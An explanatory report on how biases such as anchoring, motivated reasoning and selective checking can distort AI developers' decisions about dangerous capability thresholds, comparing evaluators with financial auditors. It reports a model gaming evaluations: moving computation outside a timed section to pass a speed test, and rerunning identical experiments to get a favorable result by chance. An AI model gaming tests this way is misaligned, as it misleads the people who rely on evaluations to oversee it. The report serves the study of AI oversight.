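# Judgment biases among evaluators deciding whether AI models cross dangerous capability thresholds

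## How a developer decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

The companies that train the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy that names in advance the levels of dangerous ability at which the company will apply stronger safeguards. These levels are called capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

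Someone then has to judge whether a particular model has reached a particular threshold, and the recorded judgment is called a threshold decision. A wrong decision can lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards or to restrict a harmless one. Developers used to rely heavily on test scores, but models now score so high on many tests that the scores are no longer enough to decide, and the people deciding have to rely more on their own impressions. Researchers have studied biases in this kind of judgment for decades, and much of their work has been on financial auditors.

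### Three thresholds

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches one threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a biological or chemical weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's planned response includes filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, bounties for people who find ways round the filters, and security against theft of the model.

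OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. Under its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical for cyber attacks. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI placed its Astra model at this level in September 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company planned to restrict the model's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

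Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met in either of two cases. In the first, models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. In the second, AI progress runs at double its normal rate, and the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, the combined gain is ninefold, and two such years in one would bring an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' output is a much lower bar and doesn't count. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic says it will log and analyse all critical AI development work inside the company, run ambitious security projects, and publish risk assessments that a disinterested outsider has reviewed. *Derived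 from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, based on expected future models and its overall pace rather than on what it had seen from current models.

A test can directly measure very little in these definitions. Someone has to interpret "significantly help", "many" and "plausibly", and even the doubling has to be measured against an estimated baseline.

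### From the wording to the grades

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, shows where evaluators exercise judgment. The main source is the model's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and threshold decisions. A separate risk report, which Anthropic issues every three to six months, assesses the overall risk from all of a developer's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is meant to explain how the new model changes the analysis in the latest risk report, so the evaluators start from the previous conclusion and assess what has changed.

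A developer still has to interpret a threshold's wording after publishing it. In April, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons covered any model able to "significantly help" threat actors such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this because they make people more productive in general. The company applied a narrower reading, which required a major step-change like the one that continuous access to a world-leading expert would bring, and found the model below the threshold. An earlier version of the policy had used similar language, but someone still had to choose this reading, and the literal one would have put the model over the threshold. By July, Anthropic had rewritten the threshold around scarce expertise, one of two rewordings listed in its *Risk Report* (2026).

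The developer then chooses its tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three common approaches. A developer can compare the new model with an older one it has already judged safe. It can check whether the model removes a specific bottleneck, such as a beginner's lack of laboratory skill. Or it can simulate a large part of the threat from end to end. The evidence that takes the fewest resources to gather comes from a rule-out evaluation, which tests the model on a task easier than the dangerous one. A model that fails the easier task presumably can't do the harder one.

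An uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help, costs far more. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no weapons background to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview; everyone had 16 hours. Graders checked the protocols for 18 errors, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 errors would be notable. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3, against 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group, so the model helped, but not enough to reach the threshold Anthropic had chosen.

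The choice of task matters at least as much as the pass mark. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two results. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol, compared with people with only the internet. In a 153-person trial in a real laboratory, access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. An evaluator who saw only the first result would probably be more worried than one who saw only the second.

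A score also depends on how hard the testers try. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance, through better instructions, more tools or more time. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than a determined attacker would find it, and METR lists full elicitation among the common elements of safety frameworks. Anthropic's staff ran the automated biology tests on several snapshots, which are copies of the model from different points in training, including a version without its safety training. They studied the failures, rewrote the prompts and reported the highest scores. The slower human trials used an earlier snapshot, which staff chose partly from what they knew about how the snapshots differed. Staff also found a bug in the AI research tests that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could process at once. They re-ran the tests on the older model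 and Anthropic's earlier decisions stood, though other such bugs may remain.

More than a dozen specialists probed Anthropic's Mythos Preview on biological weapons and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 meant something like a consultation with a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant insight that few experts in the world could offer. Anthropic treated a median of 2 as a meaningful signal for the threshold on known weapons. For novel weapons, it wanted a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4. The raters had to judge for themselves whether a helpful conversation deserved a 2 or a 3. Several noticed that the model seemed most useful in the fields they knew least, and one pointed out that people may fail to spot errors outside their own field.

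People are still involved when scoring is automated. In two of the AI research tasks, Mythos Preview cheated in ways Anthropic hadn't seen before in those tests. For instance, it got around a speed test by moving the computation outside the timed part. Anthropic discarded the flawed runs, and human reviewers checked every top-scoring run.

### Saturation and the final judgment

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates safe from dangerous levels of ability. Mythos Preview had saturated many of Anthropic's tests. In one task, it had to make a piece of code run faster and achieved a 399-fold speed-up. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of human work. Anthropic had used the whole set of research tasks to rule out the ability to automate AI research, and it stopped counting the results towards its decision.

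A rule-out evaluation is much more informative when a model fails than when it passes. Models are strongest at short tasks with a clear score, so a model may pass them all and still be unable to run a research project. A pass therefore removes the developer's reason for answering "no" without providing a good reason for answering "yes". Harder tests would help, and the Frontier Model Forum describes replacing benchmarks that have become too easy as normal practice, but Anthropic found few benchmarks at Mythos Preview's level.

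Anthropic also considered softer evidence than test scores. It looked at whether its models were improving faster than before, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and collected reports from staff who used the model, which it called "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". No formula combines this evidence with the scores, so someone has to weigh it. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below the threshold for automated AI research mainly because of one officer's qualitative judgment. It admitted in the model's system card that its capability assessments "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results". Anthropic had little to gain by making its own process sound weaker than it was, which is a reason to believe the admission.

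The final administrative steps also shape the outcome. Subject experts write up their findings and analysis, and colleagues comment on the write-up, so colleagues tend to see the evidence with an interpretation already attached. The file then goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, who makes the final determination. Under the policy, the officer also proposes changes to it, interprets it and approves relevant deployment decisions. For a full risk report, the chief executive and the officer decide together, then notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust have to give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create.

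Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is less urgent when the developer will apply the safeguards either way. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for known biological weapons, but it applied the matching safeguards. The decision matters most when the safeguards aren't already in place and would be expensive to add.

### Who decides at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

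At OpenAI, a panel of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the process and makes recommendations. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the arrangement. These roles may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

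Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function" without naming it. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) is a little more specific, stating that a Launch Review forum approves model releases, alongside a council of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, the parent company. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its main ones as an early warning. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the main one and that the risk is acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold. That may often be sensible, but it means that the early warning also depends on judgment. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

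### Four pressures on judgment, and why auditors are the comparison

Anchoring is the tendency of an initial number or description to pull later estimates toward it. An evaluator who starts from the last risk report or a colleague's draft has an anchor before seeing the new results.

Confirmation bias means seeking, weighing or interpreting evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. An evaluator who expects a model to fall short will easily find failures, since every model has some, but can collect impressive successes just as easily when expecting danger.

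Time pressure limits how much evidence evaluators can gather and how carefully they can consider it. Anthropic released the system card for Mythos Preview six weeks after the model's first wide internal use. One set of outside tests on AI research had such severe time limits that the results show only the minimum the model could do. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra's cyber abilities after a few days of results.

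Incentives affect even evaluators who mean to be honest. A verdict of "above the threshold" can delay a developer's product or add to its costs, and the people who deliver the verdict usually work for that developer. A developer may also gain from sounding cautious or from advertising how powerful its model is, so incentives may not always favor a verdict of "below".

Financial auditors work under the same four pressures. An auditor examines a company's accounts and judges whether they meet an accounting standard. The standard depends on words like "material", which no calculation fully settles, much as a capability threshold depends on "significantly". The work has a deadline, and the client, who wants a clean opinion, often pays for it. Because auditing is an old profession with many practitioners and extensive records, researchers have run experiments on working auditors, surveyed them,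 and compared their opinions with what later happened to their clients. No comparable research exists on the few people who make threshold decisions.

The comparison with auditors is imperfect. Most of the people involved in the decision are employees of the developer, which makes them more like a company's own accountants than an outside auditor, though Anthropic bars people with a financial stake in it from its external reviews. Auditors also get better feedback. False accounts tend to be exposed when a company runs out of money, whereas a developer that wrongly places a model below a threshold may never find out if nobody misuses the model.

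## Theory: what counts as a biased judgment and how it changes the decision

Bias shows up only as a pattern of errors in the same direction. A single threshold decision can't reveal it, because a developer can get the decision wrong without anyone being biased, and a biased evaluator can be right by luck.

Suppose the evidence about a new model, read properly, supports an 8 percent chance that it has a dangerous capability. Three evaluators who estimate 3, 8 and 13 percent are noisy because they disagree about the same case, but they aren't biased as a group because their average is correct. If they instead estimate 2, 4.5 and 7 percent, they are still noisy but also biased, because their average is too low. A developer can reduce noise by averaging more people's estimates, but this doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares.

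The 8 percent expresses honest uncertainty, so an evaluator who reports it has made no mistake, whatever the model turns out to be able to do. Deliberate caution is a choice about how to act on the estimate. Anthropic made such a choice when it applied the safeguards for known biological weapons to Mythos Preview without being confident that the model needed them. An evaluator who believes 8 percent but reports 15 to be safe has mixed caution into the estimate, and whoever acts on the number may then add more caution.

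### The cutoff for applying safeguards

Doctors have a similar problem when they must decide on treatment before they know whether a patient is ill. The usual solution, which *The threshold model revisited* credits to Pauker and Kassirer, is to find the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected value, and to treat when the patient's probability is higher.

For an AI model, let p be the probability that it has the dangerous capability. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, such as delayed sales and blocked legitimate research, and M the cost of a miss. If the developer applies safeguards, it pays F only when the model is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × M. Safeguards are the cheaper option when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

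p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, then F = 1, M = 19 and the cutoff is 1/20, or 5 percent. We can also use the formula to infer from someone's cutoff how bad they consider a miss relative to a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

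M covers only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. If they would prevent only half the harm, M falls to 9.5 and the cutoff rises to almost 10 percent. The cutoff also depends on whose losses are counted, because the developer bears most of F while the public would bear most of M. A developer that counted only a quarter of M would have a cutoff of about 17 percent, and would leave a model at 8 percent without safeguards even if its estimate were perfect. Outsiders who see only the final decision can't tell whether it came from a biased estimate or a high cutoff, since they would need to know both the probability and the cutoff.

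### Two ways to get the wrong answer

Now suppose the developer put its previous model at 1 percent. An evaluator starts from that figure, moves halfway to the 8 percent the evidence supports, and stops at 4.5 percent. That is below the 5 percent cutoff, so the evaluator wrongly recommends no extra safeguards. The evaluator has more than quadrupled the old estimate, so they could easily feel they had responded strongly to the new evidence.

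This mistake does fairly little harm on average. At a true probability of 8 percent, the expected loss is 1.52 without safeguards and 0.92 with them, so the wrong decision adds 0.6 times the loss from a false alarm. At a true probability of 50 percent, the same decision would add 9 times that loss, but an evaluator who starts at 1 percent and moves halfway to 50 would reach 25.5 percent and decide correctly. This bias changes the decision only when the evidence supports a probability between 5 and 9 percent. A stronger pull toward the anchor would widen that range and allow much larger losses.

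Bias can also come from checking only some of the answers. Imagine that a developer asks 16 employees whether a model can do a certain kind of research, much as Anthropic has surveyed its own staff. Four believe it can and twelve believe it can't, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The developer therefore gets six "yes" answers, three from each group. It finds six surprisingly high and rechecks only those answers. The three employees who misread the question change their answers to "no". The developer never rechecks the employee who meant "yes" but answered "no", so the final count is three instead of four.

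Every correction was accurate, and three is closer to the truth than six. But rechecking only the "yes" answers can only lower the count. If the developer had rechecked only the "no" answers, it would have found the one mistaken "no" and ended with seven. Rechecking everyone gives four. If the developer had decided beforehand that four would be a cause for concern, its choice of whom to recheck would determine whether the count reached that threshold.

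In Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos Preview, reviewing the top-scoring runs for cheating could only lower the estimate of what the model could do, and rewriting prompts after failures could only raise it. Evaluators may do much more of one kind of checking than the other, depending on which result they expect or want, and this would bias the estimate.

### Anchors, expectations and wishes

One explanation for anchoring is that people adjust from a starting number but stop too early. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, note that experts do this too, and that people adjust even less when distracted. In their example, an imaginary forecaster would have guessed that AI with general human-level ability will arrive in 2200. When first asked whether it will arrive before 2050, the forecaster instead guesses 2081, or 2065 while also doing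 a distracting task. If this explanation is right, time pressure will tend to increase anchoring, because a hurried evaluator has less attention for adjusting away from last quarter's conclusion.

Confirmation bias doesn't require a stake in the answer either. In an experiment by Wason, which Roy-Stang and Davies describe, participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and could test as many other triples as they liked to work out the rule behind them. The rule was simply that the numbers went up, but only 21 percent of participants found it. Most of the others settled on a narrower rule, such as numbers rising by two. Triples that rise by two always fit the real rule, so someone who tries only those will never discover the mistake.

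Having a stake in the answer is another source of bias. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes wanting to be accurate from wanting to reach a particular conclusion. People who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They believe they have been objective because they don't notice that a different wish would have led them to different facts.

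In one of Kunda's studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Men showed no such difference. In another study, people who wanted to disbelieve some research on caffeine rated its methods lower, though they could still tell its stronger parts from its weaker ones. Kunda concluded that people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it.

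An evaluator can find a respectable reason to doubt almost any unwelcome result from a capability evaluation. A high score might come from cheating or from questions that leaked into the training data, and a low one might come from poor elicitation, all of which do happen. Under Kunda's account, the bias should be strongest where the evidence is ambiguous, and saturation has made much of the evidence on capability thresholds ambiguous.

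### Moral seduction against reputation

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, applied this psychology to financial auditors after the collapse of the energy company Enron. They argued that most auditors who approve bad accounts drift into it through a process they called moral seduction, rather than through corruption.

Moore and colleagues hypothesized that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, came to approve the company's accounts through concessions that started small and grew. In the first year, an auditor lets a client keep an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second year, the client goes slightly over the edge, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third year, the auditor accepts a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit.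 By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are covering up the violation together.

They also argue that people are more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. This is a concern wherever a senior person at a developer signs off a threshold write-up that others have drafted. They add that accountability can backfire, because people who must justify themselves to a boss with known views tend to find reasons for those views. People become more self-critical when they answer to someone whose expertise they respect and whose opinion they can't guess. Arthur Andersen had an internal group to uphold standards, but the firm's leaders overruled it on Enron.

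Economists have a more optimistic account, in which auditors stay honest because dishonesty would cost them too much. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, summarise DeAngelo's 1981 version. An auditor bids low to win a client, loses money in the first year, and earns it back later because a familiar client is cheaper to audit. The client can then pressure the auditor by threatening to leave, which would end those later profits. But an auditor caught bending the rules for one client could lose all the others, so large firms, which have more fees to lose, should be more independent. Simunic and Stein objected that the argument requires auditing to get much cheaper with familiarity, which nobody had shown.

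Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, found some support for the economists. They studied 2,439 American companies in financial difficulty that were audited by one of the largest accounting firms. The clients that mattered most to a local office were more likely to receive a formal warning that they might not survive the year, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of losing fees made auditors lenient. Reynolds and Francis attributed this to the greater damage to an auditor's reputation, and the greater risk of a lawsuit, when a large client fails. However, they assumed that auditors judged small clients objectively, so their comparison couldn't detect leniency toward all paying clients.

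Moore and colleagues replied that lawsuits and lost reputation are distant and uncertain, while the pressure to please a client is immediate. A firm with hundreds of clients can withstand losing one, but the career of the partner who depends on that client may not. Deterrence also works poorly on people who don't know they are doing anything wrong. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this by comparing people's public statements with their private judgments. Affiliation with an interested party swayed both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective, which suggests that they believed their own biased assessments.

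In *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, Nelson (2006) argued that Moore and colleagues had underrated how much recent reforms changed the incentives of auditors and clients, and wanted more research before any further changes. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform.

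The economic account looks weaker for AI developers than for auditors, because a bond against cheating only works if someone is likely to discover the cheating, and a developer's miss may never be discovered. The moral seduction account fits fairly well, since evaluators judge each new model against a conclusion that they or their colleagues have already defended. But evaluators don't always drift toward the earlier conclusion. Anthropic declared its threshold for automated AI research met after finding earlier models below it.

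### When prior beliefs are reasonable

Sceptics have long argued that much of what looks like motivated reasoning is ordinary use of prior knowledge. People often hope that what they already believe is true, so their wishes and expectations predict the same behaviour. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, call this the observational equivalence problem and regard it as unsolved. Researchers also disagree about whether people update their beliefs more on good news than on bad, or whether the design of the experiments only makes it look that way.

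The same objection applies to the anchoring example above. Staying close to the old estimate is an error there only because the 8 percent already accounted for everything known about the previous model. If the 8 percent came only from a few unreliable new tests, staying close to the old estimate might be correct.

Extra suspicion of alarming results can be reasonable too. Suppose that 1 percent of models like this one are dangerous, that every dangerous model passes a certain test, and that 4 percent of safe models also pass because of bugs or cheating. Out of 10,000 models, 100 dangerous and 396 safe ones would pass. An evaluator who suspects that a pass is spurious will be right about four times in five. But a model that passes still has about a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, which is four times the cutoff, so leaving the safeguards off while checking the result would be a mistake.

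Some experiments have tried to separate wishes from expectations. In Kunda's caffeine study, men presumably held much the same beliefs about caffeine as women, so prior beliefs alone don't easily explain why only the women resisted the article. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto, who asked people separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of an invented study of the policy, some without seeing its results. Both beliefs and preferences affected their judgments. Prior beliefs therefore probably explain part of the effect, but not all of it, so one evaluator's doubts about one result are poor evidence of bias. Giving the same results to people who want opposite conclusions would provide better evidence.

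### Bias toward false alarms

Under these theories, evaluators can also overestimate danger. If the estimate for the previous model was 12 percent and the evidence on a new, narrower one supports 3 percent, an evaluator who adjusts only halfway will settle on 7.5 percent and recommend safeguards that a 3 percent estimate doesn't justify. Motivated reasoning can have the same effect on someone who has built a career on finding dangers, or on a company that wants its model to sound powerful. Roy-Stang and Davies point out that people who constantly see predictions of doom may come to think AI more dangerous than it is, while repeated assurances from companies may have the opposite effect. The strictness that Reynolds and Francis found among auditors could be an example of such overcaution, because a warning that mainly protects the auditor may be unfair to the client.

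Under the assumptions used here, one miss does as much harm as 19 false alarms. The 5 percent cutoff already reflects the extra caution this justifies, so inflating the estimate as well would count the same concern twice.

### A formal model of late detection

Unbiased evaluators can still underestimate danger if their tests are imperfect. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this, which places danger on a single scale and takes the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. The model assumes that tests never detect a level beyond the AI system's true ability and detect levels within it only some of the time, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

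If the tests detect danger at a constant rate k per unit of the scale, the chance that they detect nothing between the threshold and a system d units above it is e^(−kd). As d grows, the average underestimate levels off at about 1/k, so doubling the detection rate halves the error.

Bova and colleagues ran examples in which danger is scored from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. With fairly insensitive tests, the chance of never detecting the crossing was just under 10 percent, and detection came 1.5 steps late on average. Tests four times as sensitive cut the delay to half a step. The researchers then made testing very sparse above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the resources to build harder tests. The chance of a miss rose to 40 percent with the weaker tests and from almost nothing to around 10 percent with the stronger ones. When they moved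 the threshold into the sparsely tested region, the chance of a miss passed 80 percent in both cases. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe real tests, but they show how much detection depends on having good tests just above the threshold. If the tests are saturated, there may be none in that range, in which case a miss is certain under the formula.

Bova and colleagues warn that evaluators who anchor on past trends may be slow to foresee a sudden jump in danger, and so build harder tests too late. They also describe how motivated reasoning could lead evaluators to dismiss the first warnings as false positives, often close to a deadline. The evaluators might then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal, perhaps by designing new tests for that purpose.

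They didn't simulate this, but their formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. The weaker tests in their example correspond to a k of about 0.5, which gives an 8 percent chance of a miss by the time systems reach the top of the scale. If evaluators wrongly dismiss half of all detections at random, k is halved and the chance of a miss rises to 29 percent. With the stronger tests, it stays below 1 percent because there are so many detections that evaluators are unlikely to dismiss them all. The stronger tests lose this protection if evaluators use one favourite explanation to dismiss every detection.

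## Published decisions on the threshold for automated AI research

Between November 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic repeatedly had to judge whether its models could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. It answered no until 10 November 2026, when it declared the threshold met. Its published reasons and other people's objections to them make this the best-documented series of threshold decisions so far.

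### Counting staff opinions

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the threshold was whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. The threshold was later raised. Anthropic surveyed staff and would have treated the threshold as reached if a majority thought the model could do the job. The survey found no such majority, and Anthropic placed the model below the threshold.

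Heavy users of a model are sensible people to ask because they see it fail at long, badly defined work that no benchmark includes. A majority rule also stops one or two enthusiasts from deciding the result. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, nevertheless criticised the criterion. A majority rule gives a "no" whenever fewer than half of respondents think the model can do the job. But if 40 percent of experienced colleagues think it can, it's hard to be confident that it can't, and a developer using the 5 percent cutoff from the earlier example would probably want safeguards already.

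Staff also estimated how much the model raised their own productivity. The median answer was a doubling and the average was more than threefold, according to a critic quoted in *wunan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The critic pointed out that Anthropic's tests of AI research were all close to saturation, so there was very little evidence against an imminent acceleration. The critic also suspected that staff had overestimated their productivity gains, which is plausible because developers in a METR trial had done the same. But if staff misjudge their own productivity, their opinion that a model can't replace a colleague is also less reliable. An evaluator who discounts the productivity estimates but accepts that opinion needs a reason for treating them differently.

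In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 could carry out long software engineering tasks to a high standard but was "far from" fully automating research and development in important fields. The company rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

Anthropic's case included a survey of 16 staff in which the lowest possible answer was "under 50 percent". Someone who gave the model a 1 percent chance and someone who gave it a 45 percent chance would have chosen the same answer. If all 16 had believed the chance was 30 percent, the survey would have looked like unanimous support for Anthropic's conclusion.

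Five people, however, gave worrying answers. Anthropic asked them what they had meant, and the number fell. Asking was reasonable, because a question about replacing a colleague is easy to misread. But Anthropic didn't question the people who had given reassuring answers, so this was the one-sided checking described earlier.

In May 2026, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. It criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options, and title and framing, which could have anchored respondents. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and with 16 respondents each answer is 6 percent of the total. METR's more basic objection was that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely, which Anthropic had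 argued was still far off.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of any public reports that the model had automated a whole field since its release. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. Unlike the people making threshold decisions, METR could look at what happened in the months after the release.

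The answer options, the miscounted blank and the choice of whom to question are all on record, so METR could show that Anthropic's procedure was open to bias, but not that bias had produced the conclusion. The five people may really have misread the question, and the conclusion seems to have been right. Anthropic would have had to question the other 11 people in the same way to find out whether the selective follow-up changed the result.

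### One officer's judgment of Mythos Preview

By April 2026, Anthropic had raised the threshold to replacing its whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress, but in its survey about Claude Mythos Preview it still asked about entry-level staff. Of the 18 people who answered, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of improvements to the software around it. Even if the other 13 put the chance at zero, the average of the 18 answers would be about 17 percent.

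Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had for the previous model, but it disclosed that it hadn't held one this time. The earlier drop is some evidence that these numbers would fall too. But the previous model was weaker, and Anthropic had questioned only the people who gave worrying answers. It then used the result of that selective check as a reason to discount the new survey without following up on any of the answers.

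The survey couldn't have decided the matter, because a model that can replace one beginner may be far from replacing everyone. Respondents also listed weaknesses that are very important in research, including poor judgment about what to work on, trouble managing vague, week-long tasks, and failure to verify results.

The decision was based mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment that the model didn't seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The officer formed this judgment by talking with employees and watching how their research was going. Anthropic conceded that the basis for the judgment was hard to make clear to outsiders, because the model did so well on tasks defined clearly enough to serve as formal tests.

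To convey the officer's impression, Anthropic published three examples of the model's failures. In one, a user caught four factual errors in a technical tutorial the model wrote, and kept finding errors after twice asking it to check its facts. In another, the model gave two confident but contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's own software worked, when a single test would have settled the question. In the third, it ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a favorable measurement by chance.

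A human researcher who did these things would worry their manager. Anthropic added that better prompting probably wouldn't remove such problems, because several employees had been working on them for months. But staff found the examples by searching internal reports of problems with the model, and such a search will turn up failures however capable the model is. The examples show what kinds of mistake the model made, but not how often it made them or how much it sped up research despite them.

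Anthropic considered whether the model could greatly speed up research without being able to replace researchers. It thought this unlikely, because so many talented people and so much computing power were already devoted to improving its models. It reasoned that to double the pace, AI would need to be good enough to replace many senior researchers or have extreme abilities in a few central areas of the work. Anthropic expected its staff to notice abilities like that.

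### Overall progress and progress caused by AI

Anthropic's argument about causes was probably the strongest part of its case. It wanted to detect a dangerous feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. A company can also make faster progress by hiring more people or buying more computers, neither of which starts such a loop. A threshold based only on the overall pace of progress would not distinguish between these causes.

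Anthropic measured the overall pace of AI progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. The company compares how fast this number has risen recently with how fast it rose before. If progress hasn't sped up, Anthropic reasons, then AI isn't causing an acceleration. This assumes that progress wouldn't have slowed down without AI, which could be making up for new ideas getting harder to find. If progress has sped up, someone has to work out why.

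The gains from Mythos Preview were above the previous trend, so Anthropic could no longer use the trend to rule out an AI-driven acceleration. It attributed the gains to factors other than AI and placed the model below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. METR later similarly judged that other factors had probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, which was part of the same period.

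Distinguishing AI's contribution from other causes of progress is sensible, but it leaves more to the evaluator's judgment, because a benchmark trend can show that progress has doubled without showing why. An evaluator reluctant to declare the threshold met can keep asking for stronger proof that AI was responsible, and one eager to declare it can credit AI with improvements that came from new staff.

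Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned a claim that Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive, whereas some other critics thought Anthropic was understating the effect of its models. Read literally, the claim means that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having its employees do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely.

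Outside testers had the same difficulty as Anthropic. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test the newer Claude Mythos 5 and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but thought a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

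### The dispute over a factor of two

By August 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In that month's risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic had also written a private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that the acceleration was 1.97 by one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing this as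 roughly two than as less than two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold.

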